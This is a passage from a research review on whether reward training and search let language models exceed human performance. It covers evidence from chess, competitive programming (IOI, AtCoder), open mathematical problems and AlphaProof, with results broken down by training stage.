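Here $R_0$ is the success rate at a reference amount of computing, $C_{\text{ref}}$. Under this law, every doubling of computing adds the same number of percentage points. If a doubling adds 3 points, going from 50% to 65% takes five doublings, or 32 times the computing. The law cannot hold forever, because a success rate can't exceed 100%, but measurements taken while the rate is still rising give little evidence about where it will level off. Forecasts from either law were highly reliable up to about twice the computing in mathematics, and less so in coding and planning. A forecast that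 a hundred times the computing will make a model better than the best person goes well beyond what these studies tested.

### Gains inside and outside the trained subject

Premise 5 concerns only new problems of the same kind, so it can hold even if a model trained to prove theorems gets no better at law. The curves above give this premise some support because they measure success on problems the models had not trained on.

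Transfer to other subjects is much less reliable. Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking Barriers*, compared 14 openly available models with the base models they came from, on 16 tests of mathematics, programming and general reasoning (including medical, legal and financial questions). On average, accuracy rose by 3.57 percentage points in the subjects a model had trained on and fell by 1.48 points in the others.

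Individual models varied widely around these averages. Six of the 14 got worse even in the subjects they were trained on. One model trained on programming gained 30 points there and lost 23 elsewhere, while another, trained on mathematics and programming, gained 30 points in those subjects and 46 outside them. The paper's figures for individual models also give an average loss outside the trained subjects of about 1.0 point, not 1.48. The models also differed in their training methods and data, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of the subject.

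One team trained three copies of a 1.5-billion-parameter model in the same way, each on 40,000 problems from a single subject (mathematics, programming or general reasoning). The copy trained on mathematics also improved at programming, but both it and the copy trained on programming got worse at general reasoning. The copy trained on general reasoning improved at mathematics but got significantly worse at the general reasoning tests.

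Hu and colleagues attribute this to the structure of the tasks. Mathematics and programming both require strict sequences of logical steps, while a legal question and a medical one may have little in common. A model trained on financial questions, for example, fell from 64% to 48% on a test of checking claims against tables. "General reasoning" covers many kinds of problems, so success on some is weak evidence about the rest. All the models were small, and larger ones may transfer their gains better. But the executive who spoke to Kantrowitz also saw limits on how far the gains generalise, and said that models from different companies were diverging as each company chose which tasks to emphasise.

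### Where more reward training added nothing

Reward training can also fail to improve a model on the tasks it practises. In *A Learning-Rate-Gated Failure of GRPO in a Small Language and Vision-Language Model*, Gan, Cai and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model to operate simple web pages by clicking, typing and selecting. After learning from demonstrations, the model completed 49.1% of 55 test episodes. The team then ran GRPO 18 times with different settings. The best runs scored 3.6 percentage points higher, with an interval from 0 to about 11 points, so chance could explain the difference.

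The size of the updates mattered most, and larger updates only made the model worse. Success fell to 33.3% at a learning rate of 0.00001 and to zero at 0.00002. Adding a KL penalty of weight 0.05 at the higher rate prevented the collapse, but the model then succeeded and failed on exactly the same episodes as before training. This illustrates the dilemma of a fixed reference, since the penalty prevented improvement as well as collapse.

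The team's explanation is that the model chose its actions differently in training and in testing. In the tests it always picked the most probable next token (greedy decoding), while in training it sampled at random, as GRPO requires. On these tasks greedy decoding succeeded 49% of the time and sampling only 32% to 38%, so training was improving a worse way of acting than the one used in the tests.

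To check that their training worked at all, the team chose ten other tasks on which sampling did better than greedy decoding. In one, drawing a line, greedy decoding never succeeded but sampling did more than half the time. The same training raised success on these ten tasks from 20% to 42% (95% interval for the gain, 8 to 40 points). This supports the explanation, but the model's initial success rate also differed between the two sets of tasks, which could account for some of the difference in results.

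In a separate pilot on five tasks, training on expert demonstrations raised the base model's success rate from 50% to 80%, while GRPO added nothing whichever version of the model it started from. The pilot had only 30 episodes, so the 30-point gain is nine extra successes. People find tasks like these easy, so the pilot compares two ways of catching up with human performance, and the one that worked better here relied on experts who could already do the tasks.

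## Chess as a test of the argument

Chess makes it possible to test the premises separately. AlphaZero's self-play showed that the result of a game is a reward that stays correct even when play is above human level (premise 1). If a language model is still weak at chess after training on this reward, it either cannot represent strong play, rarely samples it, or fails to learn from it.

Players' ratings measure their strength. If one player's rating is $d$ points above another's, the stronger player's expected score per game, counting a draw as half a win, is

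$$E = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-d/400}}$$

A player rated 100 points above an opponent is expected to score 64% against them, and a player rated 400 points above, 91%. Ratings are comparable only within one pool of players. *Language Models That Play Chess and Explain Their Moves* (Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen, 2026) reports that the median grandmaster is rated 2730 in blitz (fast chess) on Lichess.

### What a transformer can represent

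Nearly all language models are transformers, a type of neural network. *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (Ruoss, Delétang et al., 2024) tested how well a transformer can play chess without search. The researchers took positions from 10 million human games on Lichess and used Stockfish to estimate the chance of winning after every legal move. This produced 15.3 billion estimates, which would take a single copy of Stockfish about 24 years. They then trained a transformer with 270 million parameters to predict the estimates. The program plays the legal move with the highest predicted chance of winning, without looking at the opponent's possible replies.

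The network reached a Lichess blitz rating of 2895 against people. Memorisation can't explain this, because almost every game soon reaches a position that is not in the training data. The network also solved 95.4% of 10,000 chess puzzles, and only 1.33% of the puzzle positions had appeared in training. But its Lichess rating against other programs was only 2299. In a tournament between programs, its rating was 412 points below that of Stockfish at the setting that had produced its training data, which corresponds to an expected score of about 9% against Stockfish.

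The result supports premise 2, since it shows that even a transformer much smaller than most language models has parameter settings that give very strong play. It doesn't prove that any of these settings would beat the best human player, because a rating of 2895 is above the median grandmaster's but not necessarily above the champion's. It also doesn't show whether reward training would find such a setting, because Stockfish graded every legal move, including moves the network would never have tried, while reward training grades only the moves a model samples. The network is also not a language model, since it takes a position and a move as input and outputs an estimate of the chance of winning.

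### Training on rewards alone

*Can Large Language Models Develop Strategic Reasoning?* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) came closest to testing rewards alone. The team used GRPO to train three language models with 3 to 8 billion parameters on 19,200 puzzle positions, with the legal moves listed in the prompt. When the reward was 1 for the best move and 0 for any other, two of the three models failed to learn. The team then rewarded each move with its chance of winning, as estimated by the 270-million-parameter network. This usually worked better, but every model levelled off at 25% to 30% of puzzles solved, compared with the 60% to 80% the team gives for human experts.

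A lack of initial successes may not fully explain the failures. A typical position has about 30 legal moves, so a model that picked one at random would be right about 3% of the time, and 24% of groups of eight attempts would contain a success. But a lucky guess gets the same reward as a calculated move, and guessing right in one position teaches little about the next. The graded reward gives clearer evidence that initial successes were not the only problem, because most groups then produce an update, yet the models stopped improving far below expert level. In this experiment, premise 4 failed, at least within the budget.

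Hwang and colleagues blame a lack of chess knowledge in the base models. They asked six models, including the three base models, to write down the position after one to five given moves, and all six failed every time. When the models had to choose the better of two moves, the best model was right 53.7% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. The first test may exaggerate the lack of knowledge, because the answer had to be an exact string in a compact notation. In *Grounded Chess Reasoning in Language Models via Master Distillation*, Tang, Wen and colleagues (2026) point out that language models have trouble reading this notation because of how they split text into tokens.

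Results from an older model support the knowledge explanation. OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct, which plays by continuing the written record of a game, solved 66.5% of the puzzles that Ruoss and colleagues used and had a rating of 1755 against chess programs. It learned by imitating text that probably included many chess games, and no one has reported training it on chess with reinforcement learning.

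### Lessons from an engine, then rewards

Developers can supply the missing knowledge by distilling it from an engine (a chess-playing program such as Stockfish). Tang and colleagues gave a language model, Gemini-3-Flash, Stockfish's best line of play for each puzzle and told it to write out the reasoning as if it were discovering the solution. They then fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter model on about 39,000 of these explanations. Its accuracy at finding the first move in 900 test puzzles rose from near zero to 40.9%. The model then had enough successes to learn from in reward training, which raised its accuracy to 48.1%.

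Most of the improvement came from imitation. Increasing the number of explanations from 16,000 to 39,000 added 11.2 points, more than the 7.2 points from reward training. The gains from rewards were concentrated on easier puzzles. Accuracy rose from 51% to 65% at beginner level but fell from 26% to 22% at expert level, although with 100 puzzles per level the fall could be due to chance. A reward that gave half credit for naming the right starting or destination square slightly lowered accuracy, to 39.3%.

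*How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (Dionisopoulos, Majamaki and Ammanabrolu, 2026) examines how the data a model learns to imitate affects later reward training. The team fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on different mixtures of data, including single best moves from an engine, best lines of four to six moves (counting each player's moves separately), questions about the board, and explanations by other models. They then trained each version with rewards on four tasks: playing a move, picking the best of five moves, picking the worst of five, and listing a piece's legal moves. The best version was trained to imitate 120 million tokens of data, then trained with rewards on 16,384 problems with eight attempts at each. The table compares it with gpt-oss-120b, a much larger open model from OpenAI.

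| | After imitation | After reward training | gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plays a legal move | 54% | 98% | 94% |
| Average rank of its legal moves (0 is worst, 1 is best) | 0.58 | 0.83 | 0.66 |
| Moves mentioned in its reasoning that are legal | 47% | 90% | 70% |
| Finds checkmate in unusual positions | 10.7% | 14.8% | 78.3% |

Reward training made a large difference. Choosing legal moves at random would give an average rank of 0.5, so the model's moves were only slightly better than random before reward training and clearly better afterwards. But the improvement was narrow. On the checkmate positions in the last row, which were of kinds that the reward training had not covered, the model gained little and stayed far behind gpt-oss-120b.

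The rewards also had side effects. In one run, the share of pointless moves, such as pushing a pawn at the edge of the board or shuffling a rook, rose from 2% to 64%. Such moves are usually legal and rarely terrible, so they earn a moderate score with little risk. When the model had first learned to imitate single best moves, reward training improved its play, but its written reasoning was often unrelated to the move it chose. Training it first to imitate whole sequences of moves largely prevented this mismatch.

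Dionisopoulos and colleagues give no rating for their model and report only that it did poorly in full games against OpenAI's o3. They suspect it was weak in openings because the training positions came mostly from later in the game. As of April 2026, they knew of no language model that had reached competition level by reasoning in words.

### What puzzle scores measure

In *Generalization or Memorization?* (May 2026), Ethan Tang tested whether high puzzle scores require anything like reasoning. He trained KinGPT, a model with only 25 million parameters, on 13.4 million positions paired with their best moves. KinGPT can only name a move, but it found the right first move in 70.3% of puzzles across 20 themes, compared with 53.6% for the 4-billion-parameter model distilled from Stockfish. The two models were tested on different samples of puzzles from the same themes.

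He concludes that pattern-matching largely explains the scores of language models trained on chess. His result shows that a model can do well on puzzles without reasoning in words, but not that the larger model worked this way, since KinGPT had over 160 times as many training positions. KinGPT also didn't simply recall stored answers, because the test puzzles were not in its training data. It learned patterns that carried over to new puzzles, which is all premise 5 requires if the task is solving puzzles.

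Playing a full game is a different task. Bhaskar and colleagues had the distilled 4-billion-parameter model play 32 games against engines, and it lost them all.

### The strongest result

The October 2026 paper by Bhaskar and colleagues partly supersedes the April statement. Their model QUEEN, which has about 4 billion parameters, explains its moves in words and has an estimated rating of 2697, close to the grandmaster median of 2730. The best general-purpose model in their tests, Gemini-3.1-Pro, reached 2201, and GPT-5.6-Sol reached 2071. Both are well below the median of 2470 for FIDE masters, a title two steps below grandmaster.

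QUEEN combines two networks. One is a transformer from Leela Chess Zero, an open project modelled on AlphaZero, and it plays at a near-superhuman level without search. The other is a small general language model. Extra layers between them let the language model use the chess network's internal description of the position. The team first trained these layers on questions about the board, then fine-tuned the model on about 8,400 explanations by GPT-5.6-Sol. After that, they repeated the following procedure seven times:

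1. The model analyses a position and suggests three moves. If Stockfish judges all three to be mistakes, its own best move replaces the worst of them.
2. The model analyses the position after each of the three moves.
3. Another language model combines the three analyses into an explanation of the original position.
4. Stockfish compares the new line of play with the model's first answer, and the team discards explanations whose line is worse.
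5. The team fine-tunes the model on the remaining explanations, between 150,000 and 285,000 per round.

This is AlphaZero's method of learning from its own search, adapted to text, and it uses no policy gradient. The rating rose from 1782 to 2697 over the seven rounds. GPT-5.6-Sol's explanations were not essential, since a run that started from templates based on Stockfish's evaluations had higher ratings through the first four versions of the model.

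The rating is a rough estimate. QUEEN played 32 games, four against each of eight engine opponents rated from 1978 to 2865, and none against people. Treating each game as an independent win or loss gives a 95% margin of about 160 points either way, and draws would narrow it somewhat. The model could therefore be clearly weaker or stronger than the median grandmaster. Even at the top of that range, it would not be superhuman, because the best players are much stronger than the median grandmaster.

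It is unclear how much of QUEEN's strength comes from reasoning in words. In the paper's sample answer, the explanation names the best move first and then justifies it, so the model may have chosen the move before writing anything. The chess network is also essential. In a test run before the seven rounds of search, replacing it with a written list of the pieces cut the share of tactical positions where the model's first move avoided a mistake from 73.9% to 9.7%. To check whether the finished model merely repeats the chess network's choices, the team compared the two in positions with at least five nearly equal moves. The model chose a different move in 53.8% of them, but in such positions it can easily do so without playing much worse.

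### Comparing the routes

Imitating an engine works much better than imitating people. Frisoni, Molfetta and colleagues (2026), in *Mixture of Masters*, fine-tuned models with 50 million parameters on the games of individual grandmasters, whose ratings averaged 2,817 across those games. The models scored only about 0.6 points per game against Stockfish at its weakest level. They were small and trained on at most about 11,000 games per player, so this is not a fair test of how well a larger model could learn to play from human games. But a game record shows only the move someone played, while Stockfish can also grade all the alternatives.

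Search improves play without changing the network at all. Ruoss and colleagues measured this with two programs that had learned by self-play. Their tournament gave these ratings:

| | Network alone | With 400 simulations per move |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | 1992 | 2470 |
| Leela Chess Zero | 2418 | 2858 |

In both cases, the network with search had an expected score of over 90% against the same network without it. Leela's network without search was also 119 points stronger than the transformer trained to imitate Stockfish. Self-play with search can therefore find better parameters than imitation of a strong engine, although the two networks had different designs and Leela's was also given the moves that led to the position.

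These programs are not language models, and the evidence for adding an external search to a language model is weaker. Ethan Tang let a general 3-billion-parameter model try up to ten times per position, with Stockfish rejecting illegal and inferior moves. Its accuracy on checkmate puzzles rose from 1.2% to 21.2%. But ten different random guesses among 30 legal moves would include the best one a third of the time, so most of the improvement may have come from Stockfish's checking.

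Reward training by itself has produced the weakest play of the three routes, but it has also been tried at by far the smallest scale. The best run by Dionisopoulos and colleagues used about 131,000 attempts, most of them at single positions, compared with AlphaZero's 44 million complete games. The experiments show that a small amount of reward training does not make up for missing chess knowledge, but they leave open whether a much longer run, with self-play and search, would also fail.

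### Tasks without an engine

The successful chess projects relied on engines for several kinds of help, most of which are not yet available for unsolved problems. Stockfish supplied good moves to copy, evaluated positions in the middle of a game and rejected faulty explanations, while Leela's network gave QUEEN a learned representation of the board. For an unproved theorem, a proof checker can reject faulty work but can't provide the other kinds of help.

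Distillation also needs a teacher that is already better than people. Neither QUEEN nor the 270-million-parameter transformer played as well as the engine it learned from. If a task has exact rules and a fast simulator, developers can first build an engine by self-play, as AlphaZero's did, and then train a language model on it. The engine would then be the first system to surpass people.

Without a simulator, the outcome depends much more on what the base model already knows. Hwang and colleagues suggest that reward training has worked better in mathematics because pretraining text contains far more worked mathematics than explained chess. If they are right, the poor results in chess are weak evidence about mathematics or programming, where a base model starts with much more relevant knowledge.

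## Results above human level and what produced them

Systems built around language models have beaten the best people in competitive programming and on a few open problems in mathematics and engineering, though no language model is known to beat the best people at chess. Each of these systems also relied on test-time search, imitation of other models, or both, so its results support the argument about rewards only as far as the effect of rewards can be separated from the effects of search and imitation.

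### A win at the informatics olympiad

The International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI) is a programming contest for secondary-school students. Contestants get six problems over two five-hour sessions and can submit up to 50 solutions to each. Each problem is worth up to 100 points, with partial credit for solving easier versions. *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (Ficek, Narenthiran and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that attempted the 2026 problems during the contest, before they became public. It scored 535.4 out of 600. The best contestant scored 498.27, and a gold medal required at least 361.12.

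The system had the same hours and submission limits as the students and no internet access, but it ran on up to 760 of NVIDIA's GB300 chips. Ficek and colleagues acknowledge that the resources were unequal. The IOI did not supervise the run or include it in the rankings. Five later runs with a more standard version of the search averaged 521.7 points and ranged from 495.0 to 545.8, so the system beats the best student on average but not every time. The human contestants were also all school students, so the comparison leaves out most of the world's best programmers.

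The search had five rounds, each ending with ten submissions per problem. In each of the first four rounds, the model wrote 200 programs for each problem, and software chose ten that differed from one another and submitted them. The prompt for the next round included some earlier programs and the points they had earned on each part of the problem. In the last round, the model wrote 1,000 programs, bringing the total to 1,800 per problem. The system ran these 1,000 on 100 test inputs that the model had helped create, ranked the programs, and submitted the top ten.

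The team even accepted a weaker model so that the system could search more. Storing the model's parameters less precisely and having it draft several tokens at a time made it 3.7 times as fast, but its single-attempt score on the 2025 problems fell from 59.4% to 52.8%. That is about 317 points, below the 438.3 required for gold and far below the level of the whole system.

### Reward training in the starting model

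Ficek and colleagues trained this 550-billion-parameter model only by supervised fine-tuning on solutions written by another language model, GLM-5.2. They could not afford reinforcement learning at this size, and fine-tuning had produced most of the gains in their smaller model. The win therefore seems at first not to have depended on reinforcement learning.

But the starting model, a version of NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra, had already been through reward training. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) describes the process. NVIDIA fine-tuned the model, trained it with verifiable rewards on many subjects, including programming, and then developed more than ten specialised versions to serve as teachers for the final product. Ficek and colleagues say they started from the "RLVR-teacher checkpoint", which could mean either of the last two versions below. The scores are for LiveCodeBench v6, a set of programming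 problems.

| Training so far | Score |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 85.5 |
| Then rewards on many subjects | 87.4 |
| Then fine-tuning on other models' solutions, and rewards mainly in the humanities and social sciences | 90.0 |
| Then rewards on 3,500 programming problems | 92.4 |

If the team started from the last version, the steps that used only rewards had contributed 4.3 of the 6.9 points gained since the first fine-tuning. That gain can't be converted into IOI points, because the benchmark is much easier and the model had already solved most of it. So reward training helped produce the IOI system, but nobody has measured how much it added to the score.

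The fine-tuning data raises the same problem, because GLM-5.2's solutions reflect its own training, which may well have included rewards. The model that learned from GLM-5.2 did not surpass it on single attempts at the 2025 problems, scoring 59.4% before the team sped it up, compared with 66.0% for GLM-5.2. GLM-5.2 might have done at least as well with the same search.

### What each stage added to a smaller model

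The team also trained a model with 30 billion parameters, and this time used both fine-tuning and rewards. Its scores on the IOI 2025 problems allow a partial breakdown:

| | One attempt | Best result on each part of a problem from 200 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 130 | 272 |
| After fine-tuning and reward training | 291 | 461 |

Neither training nor repeated sampling alone reached the gold threshold of 438.3, but together they did. Using 200 attempts exceeds the contest's limit of 50 submissions. The five-round search stayed within the limit and scored slightly higher, at 468.

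Almost all the gain from training came from imitation. Fine-tuning on solutions by DeepSeek-V4-Flash raised the single-attempt score from 130 to 280 points, and reward training added only 11 more. To test whether reward training could replace the fine-tuning, the team also applied it directly to the starting model. Thirty steps raised that model's score from 130 points (21.7%) to about 149 (24.9%), compared with a final score of 48.7% when the same number of steps followed the full fine-tuning.

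This compares a large amount of imitation with a small amount of reward training. The model was trained on 1.2 million worked solutions, three times each. The version the team kept had 39 steps of reward training with 1,024 attempts per step, or about 40,000 attempts in total. That is less than 1% of the number in DeepSeek-R1-Zero's training, and the attempts did not cover all 2,847 training problems. The reward was also hard to learn from, because an attempt of up to 255,000 tokens earned one point for full credit and zero otherwise.

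*Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), NVIDIA's report on the starting model, states that the model had already received fine-tuning and large-scale reinforcement learning. The 130 points therefore don't measure what it could do before any reward training, and the experiment shows only what a little more reward training added. Breaking down the whole result would require a version of the model that had never been trained with rewards.

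### Beating the best programmers

The human competitors at the AtCoder World Tour Finals are much stronger. AtCoder, a Japanese organiser of programming contests, invites 12 finalists to each of two divisions based on their results over the previous year. In 2026 a system from OpenAI, which sponsored the event, won both exhibition matches against the finalists.

The algorithm division had five problems worth 8,300 points, according to AtCoder's *World Tour Finals 2026 Algorithm*. The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest* (2026) reports that OpenAI's system solved all five within the seven hours, while the best human scored 4,300. No human finalist solved problem C or E. The system needed about three hours for problem D. It solved E after nearly six hours and five wrong submissions, according to 안's *이젠 AI 가성비 전쟁?*, an article for the Korean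 broadcaster SBS.

The heuristic division has a single problem that contestants cannot expect to solve perfectly, so they compete for the highest score. AtCoder's *World Tour Finals 2026 Heuristic* gave them two days, required five minutes between submissions and allowed none overnight. The task was to place mirrors, beam splitters and absorbers on a grid to produce 100 given levels of brightness, with at most 200 changes to the parts. 안 reports that the system came close to the maximum of 50 billion points and scored about seven times as much as the best human.

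A ratio of scores is hard to interpret because the formula that turns brightness errors into points is arbitrary. Przemysław Dębiak, the programmer who beat OpenAI's system in this division in 2025, gave a more useful estimate. He told Understanding AI that people would probably need at least a few more days to match the system's result, though he stressed that this was hard to predict (*An OpenAI model crushed top human programmers at a world coding competition*, 2026). The organisers had chosen the problem to favour people.

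These are the clearest wins over the best living specialists, but the least is known about what caused them. Borys Minaiev, who works on reasoning models at OpenAI, said the system was a model comparable to GPT-5.6, with a small amount of software around it to use more computing during the contest. It had no internet access. OpenAI did not disclose the amount of computing, the number of attempts, the score of a single attempt or the training recipe. The hours spent on D and E suggest the extra computing mattered on the hardest problems, but the system could have used it for longer attempts or for more of them.

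OpenAI has said more about an earlier and much weaker system. *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) describes o1-ioi, built for the 2024 IOI. OpenAI gave its o1 model further reward training on hard programming problems and designed search strategies for the contest. The company found that more reward training and more computing at test time each improved performance consistently. According to The Decoder, OpenAI's 2024 entry placed in the 49th percentile, just short of a bronze medal.

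Search can also be enough to take existing models past human competitors. ALE-Agent, from the Japanese company Sakana AI, finished ahead of all 804 human participants in an earlier AtCoder heuristic contest, at a cost of $1,300. It used several companies' models without further training, and used more computing on each problem. Those models had already been trained, so the win doesn't show that rewards are unnecessary.

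### Training on a single problem

The best evidence that reward training has a separate effect comes from experiments where a model trains on the problem it is trying to solve. In *Learning to Discover at Test Time*, Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues (2026) applied reinforcement learning to one open problem at a time. They trained OpenAI's openly available model gpt-oss-120b, with rewards based on a measured quantity such as a program's speed. A run made 25,600 attempts, in 50 steps of 512, and cost about $500.

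Such a project needs only one excellent answer, so the team replaced the average reward in the usual objective with

$$J_\kappa(\theta) = \log \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[e^{\kappa R(y)}\big]$$

where $R(y)$ is the reward for answer $y$, and $\kappa$ sets how strongly the objective favours the highest rewards. With $\kappa$ near zero, training behaves as if it maximised the average. As $\kappa$ grows, the value of $J_\kappa/\kappa$ approaches the highest reward that the policy can obtain, however rarely it does so.

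Suppose a cautious policy always earns a reward of 0.9, while a risky one earns 1 on a tenth of its attempts and 0 on the rest. The cautious policy has the higher average, 0.9 compared with 0.1, but the risky one scores higher under the new objective once $\kappa$ exceeds about 23, because $0.1\,e^{\kappa}$ is then larger than $e^{0.9\kappa}$. A constant $\kappa$ did not work well on every problem, so the team adjusts it during training to limit how far each update can move the policy.

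The new objective also changes how training treats a very good but common answer. Leaving aside a KL penalty, the advantage of an answer becomes

$$A(y) = \frac{e^{\kappa R(y)}}{\mathbb{E}\big[e^{\kappa R}\big]} - 1$$

In the earlier example of coverage collapse, ordinary training favoured the runner-up (reward 0.8, probability 1/3) over the best answer (reward 1, probability 1/16). With $\kappa = 20$, the best answer's advantage is about +13.6 and the runner-up's is −0.73, so the first update moves towards the best answer.

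The method also uses search. It stores earlier solutions and usually gives the model one of them to improve. It favours solutions that have led to a high reward, with a bonus for those the model has rarely tried to improve. This rule resembles the one in AlphaZero's tree search, except that it judges each solution by the best result it has led to instead of the average.

### Results against people and against search alone

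AlphaEvolve, a system from Google DeepMind, improved on the best human results on three mathematical problems in which a construction proves a bound on some quantity. It did this through search, without changing the language models' weights. The system stores past programs and their scores, builds prompts from them, and asks the models for improvements, so the prompts get better over time.

Yuksekgonul and colleagues tested their method on the same three problems and several others. They also ran two kinds of search that used the same number of attempts but left gpt-oss-120b unchanged. One kept the best of 25,600 independent attempts. The other used OpenEvolve, an open version of AlphaEvolve, and they report its results only for the mathematical problems and the cell data.

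| Problem | Best human | Best of 25,600 | OpenEvolve | With training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erdős' minimum overlap (lower is better) | 0.380927 | 0.380906 | 0.380965 | 0.380876 |
| First autocorrelation inequality (lower is better) | 1.50973 | 1.51004 | 1.50719 | 1.50287 |
| Second autocorrelation inequality (higher is better) | 0.9015 | 0.9344 | 0.9449 | 0.9591 |
| Matrix program on an H100 chip, microseconds | 1,371 | 5,390 | – | 1,161 |
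| AtCoder geometry contest, points | 566,997 | 554,171 | – | 567,062 |
| AtCoder scheduling contest, points | 847,674,723 | 772,429,752 | – | 848,414,228 |
| Removing noise from cell data, score | 0.64 | 0.62 | 0.70 | 0.71 |

The trained system beat the best human result on all seven problems, but on four of them at least one kind of search without training did too. For Erdős' problem, which asks how evenly one can spread the differences between two sets of numbers, independent attempts achieved about 40% of the trained system's improvement over the human record and also beat AlphaEvolve's 0.380924. For the cell data, OpenEvolve achieved nearly all of the gain. The comparison may understate what search can do, because OpenEvolve's prompts grew so long that the model often ran out of room before finishing its answer.

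On the other three problems, the best of 25,600 independent attempts fell short of the best human result. But in the scheduling contest, ALE-Agent also beat the best human, scoring 848,373,282 with more capable models and no further training. Reward training in that contest made up for a weaker model. In the geometry contest, the trained system started from an ALE-Agent program that would have placed fifth, and it finished 65 points, or 0.01%, ahead of the best human.

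The method did not beat the best existing result on every task. AlphaEvolve's best result on the second autocorrelation inequality, 0.9610, was still better. The method only matched the known records on two circle-packing problems. Another program it wrote for AMD chips was not faster than the best human entry on any of the three machines tested.

The team says the policy only has to solve one problem, so premise 5 hardly applies. One program did carry over to different hardware. During training, the team measured its speed only on H100 chips, but on the older A100 it took less than half as long as the best human program.

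The reward was also more reliable on some problems than on others. Anyone can check the mathematical constructions by calculating the bound. The organisers of the programming competition found that the winning matrix program used much the same strategy as the best human-written programs but carried it out better. They also warned that its use of lower-precision numbers, which the rules allowed, could cause errors in larger applications. A biologist who reviewed the cell-data result said a better benchmark score may not lead to new biological findings.

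### Neither search nor training was enough

For the matrix program, Yuksekgonul and colleagues varied the training and the search separately. The best human program took 1,371 microseconds. The table lists the fastest program from each run. The team timed these programs with its own software, which explains the small difference from the official result above.

| | Every attempt starts from scratch | Attempts build on earlier solutions |
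|---|---|---|
| Model unchanged | 5,352 | 2,061 |
| Trained to raise the average reward | 5,329 | 1,986 |
| Trained with the new objective | 5,274 | 1,203 |

Only training combined with reuse of earlier solutions, shown in the last cell, beat the best human result. Reuse made by far the largest difference, but without training it stopped well short of the human result. Training without reuse achieved almost nothing. This is the closest real counterpart to the earlier invented before-and-after comparison, in which reward training and search passed the human level only together.

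The middle row counts against the simplest version of the argument, in which training maximises the average reward. That training was only 4% faster than search with an unchanged model. The objective that worked gives up good average performance to find one exceptional answer. Standard reward training might do better with more steps or other settings, and the team says more tuning could improve the weaker versions.

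Small changes to the method also affected whether it beat the best human result. With a constant $\kappa$ of 2, the best program took 1,484 microseconds, which is slower than the best human's. With a simpler rule for choosing earlier solutions, it took 1,329, which is faster. Each figure comes from one run on one task, so chance could explain the smaller differences, but it could not plausibly explain the gap between 1,203 and 5,274.

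All of these tasks have a reward that rises in small steps, and the current method requires one.

### Proofs, where each stage can be measured

DeepMind's AlphaProof learns from a checker that only accepts or rejects complete proofs. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes its training. The team pretrained a network with 3 billion parameters on about 300 billion tokens of code and mathematics, then fine-tuned it on about 300,000 steps from human proofs written in Lean, a formal language for mathematics.

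In the main stage, AlphaProof tried to prove or disprove about 80 million statements, which a language model had translated into Lean from about a million ordinary problems. Bad translations did little harm in training, because AlphaProof could still try to prove or disprove the distorted statements. A tree search similar to the one in AlphaZero suggested steps, and Lean checked them. The network learned from the completed proofs and disproofs, with a penalty of one point per step to encourage short proofs. This stage used about 80,000 TPU-days, where a TPU-day is one of Google's AI chips running for a day.

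Hubert and colleagues tested versions from different points in this training with different amounts of search. The final version solved about 30% of past problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) with only 300 search steps per problem. Earlier versions could not reach this level even with far more search. So reward training added something that extra search could not replace, at least within the budgets tested. Because this training started from a network that had already learned from human proofs, the experiment also separates the effect of the rewards from the effect of the initial imitation.

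For hard problems, AlphaProof can also keep training after it receives the problem. A language model generates many variants, such as simpler or more general versions, and AlphaProof practises on these as well. They provide the intermediate successes that a pass-or-fail reward lacks. The table shows the effect on past IMO problems, excluding geometry:

| Computing per problem | Problems solved |
|---|---|
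| Search for 2 TPU-minutes | 33.2% |
| Search for 12 TPU-hours | 43.7% |
| Training on variants for 50 TPU-days | 53.9% |
| Training on variants for 500 TPU-days | 58.3% |

Increasing the search 360-fold added 10.5 points. Training on variants added as much as 14.6 more, but used 1,000 times as much computing as the longer search. There is no search using that much computing to compare it with, so it is unclear how much of the second gain came from the training itself.

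AlphaProof's results are the easiest to explain, but they are not superhuman. At the 2024 IMO, it solved three of the five problems outside geometry, including the hardest problem of the contest, which only five contestants solved. Another DeepMind system solved the geometry problem, and together they scored 28 out of 42, one point below the gold threshold. Experts first translated the problems into Lean by hand, and each of AlphaProof's solutions took two to three days, far longer than the students had.

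Many mathematical results from 2026 come from models whose developers have not published the training method or the number of attempts. Even when a proof is correct and new, the decisive step could have come from reinforcement learning, better pretraining data, selection from thousands of attempts, or guidance from mathematicians. Without a test of the model before and after reinforcement learning, nobody outside the developer can tell which of these produced the result.

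### Attribution by task

The table compares the main results. "Reward" means the signal used in the reward training or search that is known for each system.

| Task | Reward | Human reference | Result | Known share of reinforcement learning | Known share of search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI 2026 | Tests of each program | Best school student: 498.27 | 535.4 | None in the last training stage; some in the starting model, effect on the score unknown | Large: with the standard search, a closely related model went from 304 to 502 on IOI 2025 |
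| AtCoder 2026, algorithm | Not disclosed for training | Best of 12 finalists: 4,300 | 8,300 | Not disclosed | Extra computing used, amount not disclosed |
| AtCoder 2026, heuristic | Not disclosed for training | Best of 12 finalists | About seven times the best human score | Not disclosed | Extra computing used, amount not disclosed |
| AtCoder scheduling contest, ALE-Agent | Contest score | Best of 804 participants: 847,674,723 | 848,373,282 | No new training; earlier training of the models not separated | All of the gain over the models it used |
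| Matrix program on an H100 | Speed, if correct | Best competition entry: 1,371 microseconds | 1,161 | Necessary in the tests: 2,061 without training, 1,203 with it | Necessary in the tests: 5,274 without reuse of solutions |
| Erdős' minimum overlap | Size of the proven bound | Best published bound: 0.380927 | 0.380876 | About 60% of the improvement over the human record, together with reuse of solutions | About 40% from independent attempts alone |
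| First autocorrelation inequality, AlphaEvolve | Size of the proven bound | Best published bound: 1.50973 | 1.50317 | No new training; earlier training of the models not separated | All of the gain over the models it used |
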